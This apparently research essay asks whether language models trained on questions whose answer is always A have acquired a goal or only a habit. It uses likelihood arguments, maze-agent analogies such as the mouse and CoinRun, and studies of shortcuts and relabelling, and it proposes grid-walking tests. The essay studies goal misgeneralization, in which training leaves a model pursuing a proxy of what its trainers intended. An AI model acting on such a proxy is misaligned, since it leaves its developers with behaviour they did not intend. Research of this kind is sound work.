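Suppose a model answers n shuffled questions and picks A every time. If it seeks A but makes errors at a rate ε, the probability of this result is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The probability is the same if it follows the rule "always output A" with the same error rate. Averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1, both descriptions give 1/(n + 1). For the 135 test questions that Mishra and colleagues used, each description has a negative log-likelihood of 4.9.

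More questions cannot distinguish an agent that seeks A from a rule that always outputs A, so the answer depends on the prior probabilities. Suppose there are five equally likely goals, the four letters and the correct answer, and four equally likely rules, each of which always outputs one letter. "Seeks A" then has a prior probability of 1/5 among the goals, and "always outputs A" has 1/4 among the rules. If an agent and a rule are equally likely at the start, the probability of an agent is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.25) = 44%.

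MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) describe the general problem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, where they measure how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does. Any system that always responds to the same input in the same way can get the highest possible score if its goal is to produce its own outputs. They therefore suggest measuring goals that concern the effects of a system's outputs, and they prove that a system scores zero for anything it cannot affect. On an ordinary test, answering A affects only the answer itself.

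A single choice can be more informative when the action needed varies. In one of their examples, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse always goes to it. A system that always gives the same output can't imitate this mouse, but one that follows the simple rule "turn towards the cheese" can.

Longer tasks can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a model needs ten moves to reach a favoured place, each move can go in four directions, and the walls change every time. If each move the model makes has a probability of 90% under the goal and 25% under a rule that ignores the walls, the ten moves favour the goal by (0.9 / 0.25)¹⁰, or about 370,000 to 1. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), a goal-directed policy can be expected to adapt to new circumstances, and probably to select actions by their consequences.

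### The case for calling it a goal

Mishra and colleagues call their always-A models an example of goal misgeneralization in language models. The models' training was confounded in the same way as the mouse's, several of them could still solve the problems, and the preference carried over to other subjects.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show that reinforcement learning can change what a model does without removing its ability to do otherwise. They first taught Gemma 3 1B to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly after the words "Distribution: A" and refused after "Distribution: B", while Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers, but only on prompts marked A. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on the same questions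 rose from 40% to 63% when they were marked A and fell from 40% to zero when they were marked B.

Their mathematical model treats a network as a mixture of fixed policies, and training changes only the policies' weights. The weights of policies that earn less than the best reward shrink toward zero. Among the policies tied for the best reward, the one with the largest initial weight gains a larger lead.

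In always-A training, then, a policy of solving the problems that is right only 90% of the time eventually loses to "choose A". If solving is always right, the two policies earn the same reward, and solving can stay ahead if it started ahead. This fits the earlier suggestion that the larger Qwen2.5 models resisted the shortcut because they already answered nearly every question correctly, though real training also changes the policies.

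Consistent preferences could be further evidence of a goal. Brown and Young gave each of their maze agents choices between pairs of objects, then used three quarters of the pairs to assign each object a score. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training had not required this consistency, because the agents had learned to pursue one object at a time.

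Research on shortcuts offers a simpler explanation for most of this. The BERT models in Ko and colleagues' study were also trained on confounded data, and they remained good at finding answers within the first sentence. The researchers traced the models' failure on later answers to the final layer, which retained more information about individual words near the start of the passage. The models relied heavily on that information to make predictions. This explains the failure without assuming that the models had a goal of reaching the first sentence.

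A habit of outputting A would also transfer to any question with an option labelled A. Consistency is weak evidence too, because a fixed prior over letters, like the one PriDe estimates, gives each letter a score. A model could pass Brown and Young's test using only that prior.

The similarity in retained competence is also limited. The mouse uses its maze-solving skill to reach the corner, but when Qwen2.5-3B works out the right number and then answers A, its arithmetic does not help it select A.

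### The case against, and how far it goes

A model that always answers A needs only a habit of outputting A. It does not navigate or have to find different ways to reach its target. It also falls short of the stricter standard that Ngo and colleagues propose, in which a policy plans towards a goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to favoured outcomes. When a model is writing a question, some signals predict where it will put the correct answer. Even these show at most that the model represents a position in advance, not that it compares the consequences of choosing different positions.

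But this standard might exclude the mouse as well. Langosco and colleagues did not show that their networks plan, and they note that goal misgeneralization can occur without any learned optimization process. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

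So neither the lack of planning nor the lack of literal movement settles whether a position preference is a goal. But the AlphaGo example gives little reason to attribute a goal to the always-A model, because the rule "always output A" is already as simple as any goal. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a similar borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

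An always-A model is more like the CoinRun agent, with its directional proxy, than like the mouse, which can find its corner from anywhere in an unfamiliar maze. A script that only ran right and jumped collected the coin nearly as often as the trained CoinRun agent did, so much of that agent's behaviour could also be explained as a habit.

### Slots as places, letters as landmarks

The comparison with a map also depends on whether the model has learned a preference for a slot or for a letter. A slot is most like a region on a map, because it is defined by its position in the list, regardless of what is printed there. A letter is more like a landmark, because it is a visible symbol that can appear anywhere in the list.

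| In the prompt | On the map |
|---|---|
| Slot from the start or the end | A region, measured from one edge or the other |
| Context position | Distance from the start of the whole route |
| Label | A landmark, such as a flag or a wall |
| Content | The cheese or the coin |

By this comparison, a learned preference for the first slot is a location proxy, while one for the letter A is a preference for a landmark that never moved during training.

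Some models learn an answer's position relative to a landmark. In *Look to the Right*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT on questions whose answers came after the nearest word shared with the question. It scored 88.4 when the shared word came immediately before the answer and 71.6 when it came immediately after. A model trained on the full dataset scored 90.3 and 92.5, respectively. The first model had partly learned to choose answers to the right of the shared word, wherever that word was.

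A network can learn a position preference without absolute coordinates. Ko and colleagues also tested XLNet, which encodes the distances between words. After training only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence, its overall score was 45.3, compared with 88.3 after training on the same number of randomly chosen questions.

### Telling a wall from a direction

CoinRun shows how an experiment can separate two proxies that normally coincide. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow and guided the actor's training.

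The researchers first compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to the end of the level, where the wall was.

The test with the passable wall then showed that the actor was not heading for what the critic valued. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent went through the wall. An actor heading for that high value should have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but this one kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

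The actor learned a directional proxy and the critic learned a location proxy, although the two had the same training and shared most of their network.

Mishra and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, which has no critic, so researchers cannot repeat that comparison on those models. Changing the labels after training can still separate the two candidate targets, as the passable wall did.

### Relabelling the options after training

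Suppose that a model has trained on questions whose correct answer is always the first option and always has the label A. A test question then has the labels C, A, D and B from top to bottom, and its third option is correct. A second version uses the labels Q, Z, R and X. The possible results are:

| What the model learned | Answer with C, A, D, B | Answer with Q, Z, R, X |
|---|---|---|
| Output the token A | A | A, although it is not in the list |
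| Find the option labelled A | A | No clear prediction |
| Choose the first option | C | Q |
| Choose the correct content | D | R |

The first set of labels is used in the usual relabelling test. The second can also show whether the model looks for the letter in the list or just outputs it. Unfamiliar labels alone can confuse a model, so researchers should give the same questions to a control model trained on shuffled answers.

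*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) recommends giving each question several independent sets of labels and also repeating the unchanged prompt to measure random variation. Accuracy alone can hide the effect of relabelling. In the paper's experiment, GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 questions correctly both before and after relabelling, but five answers changed from correct to wrong and five from wrong to correct.

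*PolyRoute* (2026) reports a similar test after training. In this benchmark, models choose among named options that each have a description. The best fine-tuned model scored 96.6%, and reordering the options changed only 1.6% of its answers. When the researchers shifted the names but left the descriptions in place, accuracy fell to 6.5%, and in 92% of cases the model chose the option that now had the correct option's original name.

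That model had learned to follow the names, much as an agent might follow a landmark rather than go to a fixed place. It could still use the descriptions, since it scored 91.6% to 94.4% when letters, numbers or meaningless symbols replaced the names. But the names were meaningful words, and position did not predict the answer in its training, so we can't infer from this result what an always-A model would do.

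### Making the model take different routes

If a model that always answers A were following the first position rather than the letter, it would answer C when the first option is relabelled C and D when it is relabelled D. This would rule out a constant output, but the model might still be following the rule "copy the first label", which is as simple as the goal "choose the first option". A stronger test would require the model to take different actions each time to reach its choice.

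Language models can do the kind of task this requires. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids written as text, one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance, so the model showed no clear preference for one part of the map.

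The model showed some attraction to an object that looked useful. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it closer to the key. Because the key could lie in any direction, a habit of moving in one direction would not explain this.

The same design could test an answer preference. The prompt would list four options in order and place each on a random square of a grid, and the model would have to walk to its answer. Moving the walls and the options would change the moves needed to reach the first option in the list. If a model trained on always-A questions kept walking to that option, even when it knew that another was correct, describing it as an agent would predict its moves far better than describing it as having a habit of outputting a letter.

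A negative result would be harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent can have a goal but consistently fail because it lacks the ability to reach it, so the researchers would first have to check that the model can walk to any of the four options when told which one to choose.
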